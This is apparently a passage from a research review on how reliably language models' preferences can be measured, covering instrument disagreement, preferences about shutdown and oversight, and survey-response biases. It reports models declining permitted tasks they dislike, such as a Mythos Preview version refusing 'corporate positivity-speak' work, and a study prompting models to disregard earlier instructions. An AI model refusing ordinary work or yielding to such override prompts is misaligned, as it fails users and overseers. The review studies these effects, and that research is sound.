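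Fixed rules avoid disagreement between coders, but the choice of rule can still reverse a ranking. By Kozachek and Srivastava's production measure, the small Swiss model Apertus 8B was the most active in the workplaces at 90 percent, far ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 32 percent. However, that measure treats an empty file and a full report alike. In 52 percent of its open runs, Apertus wrote only boilerplate, such as a greeting or a generic template. When the researchers counted only runs with files whose content matched the records, Sonnet 4 came first with 37 percent. (This can exceed its production rate because the two measures identify files differently.)

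Human coders might not have resolved the question. Seven practitioners rated how substantive the files were, and when two of them rated the same run, their agreement was only 0.36 on a similar scale.

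## How far different ways of asking agree

Researchers usually check whether a method of measuring preferences gives consistent answers when they repeat or reword its questions. Few check whether a different method gives the same results with the same models and options. When two studies disagree, readers therefore cannot tell whether the difference comes from the models, the options or the way of asking.

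Such disagreements are common. As Hung points out, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have coherent preferences, while Mikaelson and colleagues found coherent preferences in only 10.4 percent of the pairings of model and trade-off type they tested. Hung's August 2026 study kept the models and options the same and changed only how it measured preferences.

### Fifteen outcomes and five instruments

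Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes with five instruments and took every measurement five times, which gave 11,400 answers. Three of the outcomes concern activities: free time, engaging work and repetitive work. The rest concern criticism and the model's own situation, including shutdown, human oversight and memory across conversations.

| Instrument | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
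| Forced choice | Pick one of two described situations | Fitted utility |
| Self-prediction | Predict which of two situations it would pick | Fitted utility |
| Numerical ramp | Collect points in a game where one option also brings the outcome, at an intensity given in numbers | Intensity at which the model gives up the points |
| Verbal ramp | Play the same kind of game, with the intensity given in words | Intensity at which the model gives up the points |
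| Exchange rate | State how much of one outcome it would trade for another | Logarithm of the rate |

The fitted utilities come from a statistical model closely related to Bradley-Terry. Because the five kinds of score have different units, Hung standardized them, giving each model's 15 scores on each instrument the same average and spread. This leaves only a profile of how the model rates each outcome relative to the other 14, so a model that accepts nearly everything can have the same profile as one that rejects nearly everything.

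The main analysis covers GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other three models returned too few usable answers to be included.

### Where the variation comes from

Generalisability theory, a method from psychological testing, divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. Hung obtained these components:

| Source | Variance | Share | What it represents |
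|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% | The ranking common to all models and instruments |
| Instrument × outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% | Changes in the ranking that an instrument causes in all models |
| Model × outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% | A model's departures from the common ranking that hold across instruments |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% | A model's departures that depend on the instrument |
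| Residual | 0.3279 | 31.1% | Run-to-run variation |

Suppose that GPT rates free time higher than the other models do. If it does so with every instrument, the difference adds to the model × outcome term. If it does so only in forced choices, the difference adds to the three-way term below it. Hung compared these two terms to find how much of what distinguishes one model from another depends on the instrument:

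0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876

Of the variance that distinguishes the models' profiles, 87.6 percent changes with the instrument and 12.4 percent stays the same across instruments. Together, these two parts make up only about a fifth of the total variance in the scores.

Estimation error alone would produce some apparent dependence on the instrument. To find out how much, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one fixed profile and all five instruments measured it. The instrument-dependent share averaged 27.8 percent in these simulations, was below 36.5 percent in 95 percent of them, and never exceeded 44.2 percent. The share in the real study is about twice that maximum.

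The margin depends on how much the simulated profiles differed. The five real models had similar profiles, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95. If the simulated profiles were less alike than these, the simulations contained more differences for the instruments to agree on, and more realistic profiles might give a higher baseline.

### Calculating the generalisability coefficient

The generalisability coefficient is the share of variance in a measured profile that a fresh set of instruments and repeats would reproduce. In Hung's version, only the differences between models count. For *n* instruments with *k* repeats each,

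G = V_mo / (V_mo + V_mio/n + V_r/(nk))

Here V_mo is the model × outcome variance, V_mio the three-way variance and V_r the residual. With five instruments and five repeats,

G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.0279 / 0.0803 = 0.348

With one instrument used once, nothing averages out:

G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279) = 0.0279 / 0.5521 = 0.051

A study of this second kind would reproduce about a twentieth of the variance in the profile it reports. Repeating the questions helps only a little. Unlimited repeats would remove the residual, but the coefficient for a single instrument still could not exceed 0.124 (0.0279/0.2242). In Hung's design, increasing the repeats from five to ten would raise the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.378, while increasing the instruments from five to ten would raise it to 0.516.

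Test designers conventionally ask for 0.80 when a measurement will decide an individual case. Solving the formula for *n* with five repeats gives

n = 0.80/0.20 × (0.1963 + 0.3279/5) / 0.0279 = 37.5

or about 38 instruments. This number is very uncertain, because it is inversely proportional to the smallest component in the table. If the model × outcome variance were 0.04 instead of 0.0279, 26 instruments would be enough. The formula also treats instruments as random draws from a large collection of possible ones, and researchers do not invent them at random.

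The coefficient answers a question about differences between models. Someone who wants to know how one model ranks the outcomes, whether or not other models rank them the same way, should also count the outcome variance as signal and the instrument × outcome variance as error. Hung does not report this version, but it follows from the same components:

(0.1883 + 0.0279) / (0.1883 + 0.0279 + (0.3124 + 0.1963)/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.65

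The figure for one instrument used once is 0.21. A model's full ranking is therefore easier to reproduce than its differences from other models, but the ranking from one instrument still poorly predicts the rankings from other instruments.

### Which instruments agree

Hung also averaged the profiles of all eight models for each instrument and correlated the averages between instruments. Forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, high enough that Hung suggests treating them as one instrument. The numerical and verbal ramps correlated at 0.86. But forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical ramp and at −0.29 with the verbal ramp.

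The five instruments therefore amount to about three distinct ones: choosing between situations, giving up points and naming a price. A sixth in which the model chooses between situations would mostly repeat existing measurements.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the instructions. The ramps tell the model to collect as many points as possible, so when it stops depends on how it weighs that instruction against the outcome. A forced choice contains no such instruction. Switching between the two is therefore similar to changing the framing, and the answers can differ without either measurement having failed, although the results are then not interchangeable.

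The negative correlation could also be a mistake. Hung scored all five instruments so that higher values meant greater acceptance of the outcome, and predicted that all ten correlations would be positive. Two were negative, and both involved the verbal ramp. The original study had only an unfavorable wording for that instrument, so Hung had to write the favorable one. Hung therefore leaves open the possibility that the verbal ramp's scores are reversed.

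The agreement between the ramps makes that less likely. If only the verbal ramp were reversed, correcting it would change its correlation with the numerical ramp from 0.86 to −0.86. If both were reversed, correcting them would change their correlations with forced choice to 0.29 and −0.01, which are still low. The main result does not depend on the verbal ramp either, because the instrument-dependent share stayed between 81.3 and 93.4 percent when Hung left out one instrument at a time.

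### Free time and work

Hung calculated a separate coefficient for each outcome. The last column below applies the same formula to a single use of one instrument.

| Outcome | Five instruments, five repeats | One instrument, once |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.894 | 0.36 |
| Engaging work | 0.624 | 0.10 |
| Repetitive work | 0.460 | 0.07 |
| Free time | 0.382 | 0.05 |

These coefficients show how well the instruments agree on which models favor an outcome more than others do. If all five models favored free time equally, its coefficient would be zero even if every instrument detected this perfectly, so the value of 0.382 does not mean that the models are indifferent to free time.

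The low values for free time and repetitive work have different causes. The models hardly differed on free time (a variance between models of 0.013, against 0.042 for engaging work). They differed almost as much on repetitive work (0.038) as on engaging work, but those differences varied more than twice as much from one instrument to another (0.157 against 0.068). With only five models, these variances are rough estimates.

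Only human oversight reached 0.80. For four outcomes, including memory across conversations and leaving a distressing interaction, Hung found no differences between models that held across instruments.

### Refusals and missing models

How often models gave a usable answer also depended on the instrument. They did so 71.9 percent of the time with the exchange-rate questions, which they refused 8.6 percent of the time, and 92.3 percent of the time with the verbal ramp.

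Claude Opus 4.8 accounted for about nine in ten refusals. Hung's totals imply that it refused roughly 60 percent or more of the exchange-rate questions but less than 10 percent of the others. When it did name a rate, the rate was always zero, so there is no ranking to analyze. A refusal rate from one instrument would therefore be a poor estimate of how often Claude generally declines to express preferences.

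This is why Claude is missing from the main analysis, although Anthropic makes more public use of such measurements than any other developer. Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3, a version of the same model with different later training, are also missing. Hermes often ran into the output limit and gave usable answers only 37.1 percent of the time. Hung left out all three models because the analysis required a score in every cell of the design. The results therefore apply to models that answer nearly everything.

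The analysis included Gemini even though 96 percent of its exchange rates were zero. Standardizing a profile like this magnifies the few answers that differ, which could exaggerate the disagreement between instruments. But the instrument-dependent share stayed between 78.4 and 92.5 percent when any one model was left out, so Gemini alone cannot explain the result.

### What models report and what they choose

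All five of Hung's instruments use hypothetical situations. Hung planned a behavioral test but did not build it, so the study cannot show whether a model's statements match its actions.

In its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Eleos compared the preferences the model reported with the tasks it chose. Eleos held 259 interviews with two intermediate versions of the model and also ran automated tests. According to Anthropic's summary, which gives no figure, reports and choices were weakly linked when the tasks were harmless. The model tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

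This finding also conflicts with Anthropic's choice data. In a tournament of 3,600 tasks, difficulty was among the strongest predictors of Mythos Preview's choices, and Anthropic concluded that the model likes simple, well-defined tasks less than others. Both Anthropic and Eleos had the model choose tasks to perform, but Eleos used earlier versions of the model, and the tasks may have differed too. Anthropic's difficulty scale ran from one-word answers to research problems, so its tasks may have differed more in difficulty than Eleos's. The conflict is a reason not to treat choices as the true preference and reports as the unreliable measure, because two sets of choices can also disagree.

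In one case, a stated reluctance did predict behavior. A version of Mythos Preview said in an interview that it was reluctant to write "corporate positivity-speak". It complied without protest when instructed to write it, but when told that the user did not care whether the work got done, it declined many of these tasks, though not other mundane ones. An ordinary request would not have revealed this aversion, just as a forced choice without an opt-out cannot show that a model would rather decline both tasks.

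There is also evidence that models' reports can predict their choices fairly well. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older or smaller models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate their motivation for tasks from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks and carried out the one they picked. They saw each pair twice. When a model chose the same task both times, its rating for that task was on average 12 points higher than its rating for the other. When its choice changed, the two ratings did not differ significantly.

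The ratings were also stable. Two ratings of the same task correlated at 0.88 on average, and ratings given directly correlated at 0.84 with ratings given after questions about interest, challenge, mastery, fear and value. But the tasks ranged from explaining code to counting to a billion, and the category of task alone explained 68 percent of the variance in the ratings. Such large differences make it easy for a model to report and choose consistently. The harmless tasks in Eleos's test probably differed less in appeal.

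Two measures can agree only moderately even when both are verbal. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of evidence on whether language models have positive and negative states, describes a study in which models rated how happy an experience, such as a conversation, had made them from 1 to 7 and also compared pairs of experiences directly. Across 42 models, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.47, which means that about two thirds of pairs would come in the same order on both. The measures agreed more closely in more capable models, so some of the mismatch may disappear as models improve.

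Mahajan and colleagues found that putting a model's stated priorities among values into its instructions did not consistently bring its choices in moral dilemmas closer to those priorities.

### Stated interests in a virtual house

Tagliabue and Dung tested whether the topics models raised in reply to open invitations predicted which letters they read in the virtual house. A model that read equally from all four rooms would take 25 percent of its letters from the room with letters on those topics. The table gives the actual shares, averaged over ten sessions per cell.

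| Model | Free exploration | Rooms cost coins | Rooms pay coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42.0% | 36.4% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.7% | 27.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.0% | 27% | 19% |

When free to explore, the two Claude 4 models read clearly more about the topics they had raised than about others. Opus 4 went first to the room with those topics in nine of ten sessions, and Sonnet 4 did so in all ten. For these models, writing freely and choosing from a menu gave compatible results.

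Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference between rooms, but this may be because it was trying to sample everything. In four of its ten sessions, it read exactly two letters in each room.

Costs and rewards weakened the agreement. In the cost condition, entering the preferred room cost 20 coins and entering the room with critical letters cost 2. In the reward condition, the preferred room paid 2 coins and the room with critical letters paid 20. Sonnet 4 then read an average of 4.6 critical letters and 2.5 letters on its preferred topics.

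The size of these changes is hard to interpret as a measure of how strong a preference is. Tagliabue and Dung never told the models what the coins were for, and the models often got the prices or their own balance wrong. Some repeatedly entered and left the best-paying room without reading anything. The coins also took effect only after the fourth letter, so the last two columns include some letters the models chose freely.

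Tagliabue and Dung's other experiment shows that consistent results across repeats can be misleading. They gave models 42 statements from a psychological questionnaire on wellbeing and asked how far they agreed with each. Telling Opus 4 to put its answers in a code block raised its average total from 178 to 204, on a scale from 42 to 294. The standard deviation between repeats was less than 5 points in both versions, so either one would have looked reliable by itself. A short fictional dialogue placed before the questions raised Sonnet 3.7's average by 43 points. The questionnaire failed the researchers' own standard of stability. The room experiment had better results, but it did not include a comparable test of small changes to the prompt.

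### From preferences to advice and performance

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured how five leading models ranked 72 entities a user might donate to. They then used separate conversations to test whether these rankings predicted what the models did.

| Comparison with the preference ranking | Rank correlation |
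|---|---|
| Listing 36 of the entities in order of preference | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice (more often for less preferred entities) | 0.57 to 0.83 |

The preference ranking came from pairwise choices. The advice results that correlated most strongly with this ranking also came from pairwise choices, so their correlations reflect the shared format as well as a link between preference and behavior. Dividing a sum of money uses a different format, and its correlations with the ranking are lower but still strong.

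The link nearly disappeared when the models answered yes-or-no reading questions for a user who would donate any winnings to a named entity. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the entity, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no significant relationship. In the model with the strongest effect, the rank correlation between preference and accuracy was 0.64, but accuracy rose only from 88.9 percent for the least preferred entities to 89.5 percent for the most preferred.

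On longer tasks with tools, including hacking challenges, Slama and colleagues found no significant effect, but they tested only ten entities per model and could have missed a small one. They also studied preferences about who benefits from the work rather than about the work itself. A model's dislike of alphabetical sorting might affect its performance more directly than its dislike of the charity the sorting supports. Nahum and colleagues found that models' motivation ratings before a task correlated at 0.33 with another model's judgment of how well the task was done, though this may be because models give higher ratings to tasks they are good at.

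### Why wordings agree more than instruments

Mythos Preview's task scores correlated at 0.73 to 0.89 under most of Anthropic's alternative wordings, while Hung found almost no agreement between some instruments. These results are compatible because they come from different comparisons.

Anthropic varied the wording of a single format, the pairwise forced choice. The closest comparison in Hung's study is between forced choice and self-prediction, which correlated at 0.99. Both studies find high agreement where they overlap.

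The harmful requests on Anthropic's list also raise the correlations between wordings, but they don't help distinguish the models, because every Claude model in the comparison ranked them near the bottom. None of Hung's outcomes is as widely rejected, and the 87.6 percent figure excludes whatever the models have in common.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of the variance in a model's task scores comes from a ranking that all models share, 5 percent from the model's own stable preferences, and 15 percent from preferences of its own that change with the wording. Scores from two wordings would then correlate at 0.85, so the ranking would be robust, but three quarters of the variance that distinguishes this model from others would depend on the wording.

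Different models can rank options in much the same way. When Wang and colleagues compared 20 models' scores for categories of question, the median correlation between two models was 0.79. For sectors of professional work, the correlations were around 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models showed no agreement. Choices between jobs may therefore reveal more differences between models, although some of the lower agreement could be measurement error.

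Removing the shared ranking explains only part of the gap. If Hung's components are put back together so that the shared ranking counts, two instruments would still give one model profiles that correlate at only about 0.30 on average, even with no run-to-run variation:

(0.1883 + 0.0279) / (0.1883 + 0.0279 + 0.3124 + 0.1963) = 0.30

This is far below 0.73, so the rest of the difference must come from the formats and the options. A points game differs more from a forced choice than two forced-choice prompts differ from each other. Models may also have less settled preferences about running as parallel copies than about helping someone sabotage a car.

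But different formats sometimes agree. Slama and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between pairwise choices and a complete ranking, both of which ask directly which entities the model prefers. Agreement may depend more on what the question asks for than on whether the answer is a letter or a list.

No study has yet varied both wording and instrument on ordinary activities. Hung planned to include rewordings but used only one version of each prompt. A direct test would give several models the same harmless tasks as forced choices, as ratings, and in free sessions where the materials for every task are available, with several paraphrases of each prompt. The variance calculation could then show how much of the variation is due to wording and how much to instrument, for the same tasks and models.

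## The same effects in surveys of values and opinions

Wording, option order and answer format also affect how language models answer political questionnaires and opinion polls. Research on these surveys is larger than research on activity preferences, and it began at least two years before Anthropic published its test of Claude 4's task preferences in 2025. But opinions differ from activity preferences in ways that limit the comparison.

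### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Their answers place them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 earlier papers that had used the Political Compass Test on language models. Ten of them told the model to pick one of the test's four answers. To see what this instruction does, Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all at temperature 0.

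They first showed the four options without telling the models that they had to choose one. The two versions of Mistral 7B picked an option for 71 and 76 percent of the propositions, and Llama 2 13B did so for 45 percent. Two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together gave only one valid answer out of 248. The researchers read 100 of the invalid answers from all ten models. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, but only 6 were outright refusals. In 63, it gave arguments for both sides.

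They then added increasingly forceful instructions, ending with warnings that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die. With these instructions, GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 81 percent of the time, while GPT-4 still gave almost none. The Llama 2 models followed a plain instruction to choose but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. The instruction used to force a choice therefore also affects which models a study can include, much as Hung's exchange-rate questions produced no ranking to analyze for Claude.

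Röttger and colleagues tested paraphrases on the two models that complied most, Mistral 7B v0.1 and the newer GPT-3.5. They worded the opening question in ten ways and kept the forcing instruction. Mistral's answers contradicted each other across wordings on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5's did on 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

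Each model's two most distant results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for the 2020 election. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart with all ten wordings.

Finally, the researchers removed the four options and asked for free text, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the proposition. GPT-3.5 switched sides on 19 propositions and Mistral on 23, based on the majority answer across ten wordings in each format. The switches may come from removing the options or from the change of setting, from filling in a questionnaire to writing something like a blog post. They do not come from letting the models stay neutral, because the free-text prompts still demanded a clear stance.

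Every one of these switches went from agreeing to disagreeing, so their political direction depends on which side the propositions favor. Röttger and colleagues report that most changes made the models look more right-wing and more libertarian. But a general tendency to agree with questionnaire items, or to argue against propositions in essays, could produce the same shift without any change in political outlook.

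*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of models' cultural values, describes further evidence of this tendency from a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. Such questionnaires often include both statements and their opposites, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". Correlations between agreement with the two kinds ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people but from +0.61 to +0.81 in models, so models that agreed more with the statements also tended to agree more with their opposites.

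### Newer models

Röttger and colleagues thought that more thorough training might make later models more stable. Gan, Dong and Li (*BiAxisBias*, 2026) tested eight models, most of them much newer, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked each model whether it agreed with each of 200 statements that express stereotypes, using five equivalent wordings at temperature 0. For 17.1 percent of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, at least one wording changed the answer.

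Gan and colleagues also measured how often answers change when the wording stays the same, a control that most wording studies lack. They asked the identical question three times for 40 statements per model, and even at temperature 0 the answer changed in 6.3 percent of cases. With three different wordings, it changed in 10.5 percent. More than half of the changes seen with different wordings would therefore have appeared without any rewording. The difference of about 4 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 to 7.5, so wording has a real effect, but its size is uncertain.

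The overall rate at which a model endorsed stereotypes varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across the five wordings, depending on the model. Four of the wordings ranked the models in nearly the same order, while the fifth reversed the order of 14 percent of the pairs of models. As in Hung's study, changing the type of task affected the results more than changing the wording. When the researchers turned the same 200 statements into four kinds of task, 9 of the 28 pairs changed order at least once.

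They also tested how best to allocate 200 answers per model, taking the average over 360 prompts as the reference. Using one prompt for all 200 answers gave an average error of 10.6 percentage points. Spreading the answers at random over all the prompts and statements cut the error to 1.9 points. The prompts differed in task, assigned role and tone as well as wording, so a set of simple paraphrases would probably reduce the error less.

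Didenko and colleagues found more stability in how models rank. They gave 224 short scenarios to 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each scenario offered two reasonable courses of action that reflect opposing values, such as obedience and personal freedom. A model's score is the share of its choices that favor one side. Changing the model's role, the topic, the language or the temperature sometimes moved scores by more than 20 percent of the scale, but the models kept much the same order.

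Position bias may account for some of this stability. Didenko and colleagues never swapped the options in the main experiment. Of the 141 scenarios where a word-based check could identify the side that counts toward the score, 129 had it as the second option. A model that favors second options would therefore score higher in every role and topic, which would help keep the ranking the same. A pilot study found no substantial order effect, but the researchers kept no record of how large the pilot was or which models it included.

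Newer models also still decline some questions. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (January 2026), ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally answered ethical dilemmas by stating that an AI has no moral preferences. The researchers then asked them to choose one of the options, so forced choice is still in use.

### The dispute over closed options

Researchers disagree about how a fixed set of options affects a model's answers. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey on subjects such as employment and health insurance. They read the probability of each answer letter directly from the models. With the options in their original order, the answers depended heavily on order and labels, and all the models favored the letter A.

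The researchers then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders. For base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, the averages were almost uniform, with each option receiving about the same share whatever the question. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, but their answers were still closer to uniform than to the US population's. GPT-4 matched the population best, but its answers were closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

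This is a problem for studies that measure whose opinions a model shares. A model that splits its answers evenly on everything will seem to agree most with whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion polls too. Earlier research had reported that base models were closest to political moderates, people with lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. These groups had the most evenly spread answers in those polls.

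However, a model with near-uniform average answers may still have a preference, because a strong position bias can hide it even after averaging over option orders. Some of the census questions also have no sensible answer for a model, such as whether it has given birth in the past 12 months.

*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) compared closed questions with less constrained ones, using the World Values Survey and Hofstede's dimensions, a set of scales for comparing national cultures. Models showed stronger cultural alignment when the format did not force an answer, and their answers to closed questions became inconsistent when the options were reordered. According to the review by Didenko and colleagues, Moore and colleagues found models relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open questions.

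| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | Closed answers in one order and averaged over many | Averages close to uniform |
| Kabir and colleagues | Closed and less constrained questions | Stronger cultural alignment with fewer constraints |
| Moore and colleagues | Multiple-choice and open questions | Relatively consistent |
| Röttger and colleagues | Multiple-choice answers and opinion pieces | Opposite stance on about a third of propositions |

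The first two results are compatible. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used only closed options, so they did not test what happens without them. If option order and labels distort closed answers, removing the options should make any underlying pattern clearer, as Kabir and colleagues found.

The last two results are harder to reconcile, but the difference may partly reflect how they were described. A model that keeps its stance on two thirds of propositions could be called fairly consistent or seriously inconsistent. The models and subjects also differed.

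Other studies in the same review suggest that using free text does not necessarily solve the problem. Shen and colleagues gave ten models the World Values Survey and found unstable answers with every scoring method they tried. The most robust method, which measured the probability the model assigned to each complete answer, did better than free text. The STONIC study compared models' scores on a values questionnaire with the values in their free-text responses to situations. The median correlation was 0.04 for the 14 models with usable data.

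A researcher who tries only one or two formats could therefore find support for almost any position in this dispute. Similarly, *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan and Casper, 2025) uses a case study of cultural surveys to show that narrow experiments and selective use of evidence can give an incomplete picture of a model's cultural leanings.

### Picks that disagree with their explanations

For their stereotype statements, Gan and colleagues required every reply to give a choice and the reasons for it in separate fields, which makes it possible to compare the two. A panel of three language models then judged whether the reasons endorsed the stereotype.

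The pick and the explanation conflicted in 34.2 percent of 7,959 replies. In 31.2 percent of replies, the pick counted as stereotyped but the explanation did not endorse the stereotype. The reverse happened in 3.0 percent.

This does not mean that a third of the picks were wrong, since a pick may complete the task without stating what the model believes. For example, a model asked to complete a sentence with one of two words may choose the stereotyped word because it makes the more common phrase, then explain that the stereotype is unfair. Gan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the format and do not claim that either field is more accurate.

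Judging the explanations also introduced some error. On a deliberately difficult sample, the panel's majority label matched the final human label 76 percent of the time, and 91 percent when all three models agreed. But stricter coding rules barely changed the overall rate of disagreement, which stayed between 30 and 34 percent.

Requiring an explanation may also change the choice. Choices in the two-field format matched those in the tasks' original formats in only 61.2 percent of comparable cases. Researchers who ask for a reason with each choice in an activity test should therefore also run the test without asking for one, to see whether the choices change.

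### Paraphrases that no longer fit the options

Rewording a closed question can make its answer options unusable. For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) needed many versions of Pew Research Center poll questions. Some of these questions are sentence fragments that the answer options complete. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol one fragment without its options, the model misinterpreted it and wrote five versions that did not fit the original options. When they included the options, all five new versions worked.

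The researchers used another model, Qwen3 8B, to check each paraphrase. They required its internal representations of the paraphrase and the original to have a similarity of at least 0.80, then asked it whether the original options still made sense as answers. The second check is necessary because questions that are close in meaning can need different kinds of answers. For example, "Which of these tasks would you rather do?" needs the name of a task, while "Would you rather do the first task?" needs a yes or no.

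Wording that passes these checks can still be unnatural. To get more versions, Liu and colleagues replaced individual words with synonyms and repeated only the similarity check. One version that passed reads, "Please elect the statement that more nearly reflects your personal views." If a model answers this version differently, the odd English may be the reason.

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues used the paraphrases to train base models on different mixtures of two groups' opinions, such as those of Democrats and Republicans. Before this training, the models picked the first option for at least 94.9 percent of questions in every set, so the researchers did not interpret these answers as values.

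After training, models that answered directly leaned further toward the majority opinion than their training data did, while models that wrote out their reasoning first leaned about as far as the data. Each group was trained in the format it answered in, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a single model switched formats.

Two models with similar leanings can also differ in how easily a prompt changes their answers. Liu and colleagues told versions of Llama 3.1 8B to disregard earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. Some of these versions had been trained in two stages. Those that leaned Democratic after both stages switched on 14 percent of the questions they had answered the Democratic way, compared with 39 percent for those that were neutral after the first stage and leaned Democratic only after the second. This instruction is much stronger than a paraphrase,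 but the result is a reason not to assume that a preference is stable because it was measured once.

### Values in everyday tasks

Some researchers infer a model's values from how it carries out a task instead of asking about them. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) gave six models 30 tasks, such as choosing a flight, editing an email and calculating a restaurant bill with a tip. Each model did every task 100 times, and 100 people in the United States also did the tasks. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which are now old.

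On 21 of the 30 tasks, all six models differed significantly from the people. One task offered a choice between a $50 fruit basket from a farmers' market and a $45 basket from a chain store. People chose the farmers' market basket 76 percent of the time, Claude always chose it, and each of the other models chose it at most 5 percent of the time.

The researchers later repeated a few tasks with changes to the prompt. Three paraphrases of the instructions mostly had no effect, apart from occasional shifts in the choices of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Three new orders of the options substantially changed the choices of all six models, though no order made them resemble the people's choices. Order mattered more than wording in these checks, but each covered only two tasks, and the paraphrases may have been milder changes than the reorderings.

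The requested output also mattered. For one task, the researchers originally asked for ten famous Olympic swimmers and the country of each. When they stopped asking for the countries, the models favored North American swimmers even more heavily. Having to write each swimmer's country may have prompted the models to vary the countries. Asking for a category or reason next to each choice in an activity test could have a similar effect.

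### A bias toward not acting

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' and people's answers to realistic dilemmas. The first study, described in an earlier version titled *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5.

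Some of the dilemmas set a person's own interests against other people's. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps many people. Staying is the altruistic choice, and it requires no action. In other dilemmas, the altruistic choice requires action, such as leaving a meeting to help a roommate.

People made the altruistic choice about half the time in both kinds of dilemma. The models also did so about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time on average when it meant leaving things as they were. On the Elo scale, the models' two rates are about 850 points apart.

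This effect, called omission bias, depends on the situation as well as the wording, because staying in a job and leaving a meeting are different acts. A second effect depends on wording alone. "Do you quit?" and "Do you stay?" offer the same two outcomes, but a model that tends to answer "no" will stay when asked the first question and quit when asked the second.

Cheung and colleagues measured the tendency to answer "no" with scenarios inspired by a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They asked about doing something and about not doing it, and compared the answers. The gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, they describe GPT-4o as an exception to this general tendency.

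### Open and closed questions in surveys of people

Survey researchers have compared open and closed questions since at least the 1970s, and *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their findings. A closed list makes answers easy to compare, but its options can steer people and leave out what matters to them. Open questions reduce guessing and bring out views researchers did not expect, but they can lead to more refusals and "don't know" answers.

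Survey researchers therefore often ask an open question first, to learn how people understand it, and then write the closed version. The same step could catch errors in tests of language models. If Blumer and colleagues had asked Gemini to explain what "put first" meant, they might have discovered before the experiment that it treated the phrase as an instruction to sort.

Ma and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that use language models to simulate people and found that only 11 included any free text and only 4 relied mainly on it.

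People's answers also depend on wording and order, but not always in the same way as models'. People who read a questionnaire tend to favor options near the top. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models favor the letter A even when it labels an option further down the list.

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested Llama 2 on several changes known to affect people's answers, and also on typos, which people can usually ignore. In the 13B model, reordering the options moved answers by an average of 46 points on the study's scale, while typos and scrambled letters in the same questions moved them by about 12. Mazeika and colleagues found that typos made little difference to GPT-4o, so sensitivity to typos may be largely limited to older or smaller models.

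### What applies to activity choices

The findings about order apply most directly to activity tests, as does the need for paraphrases to fit their options.

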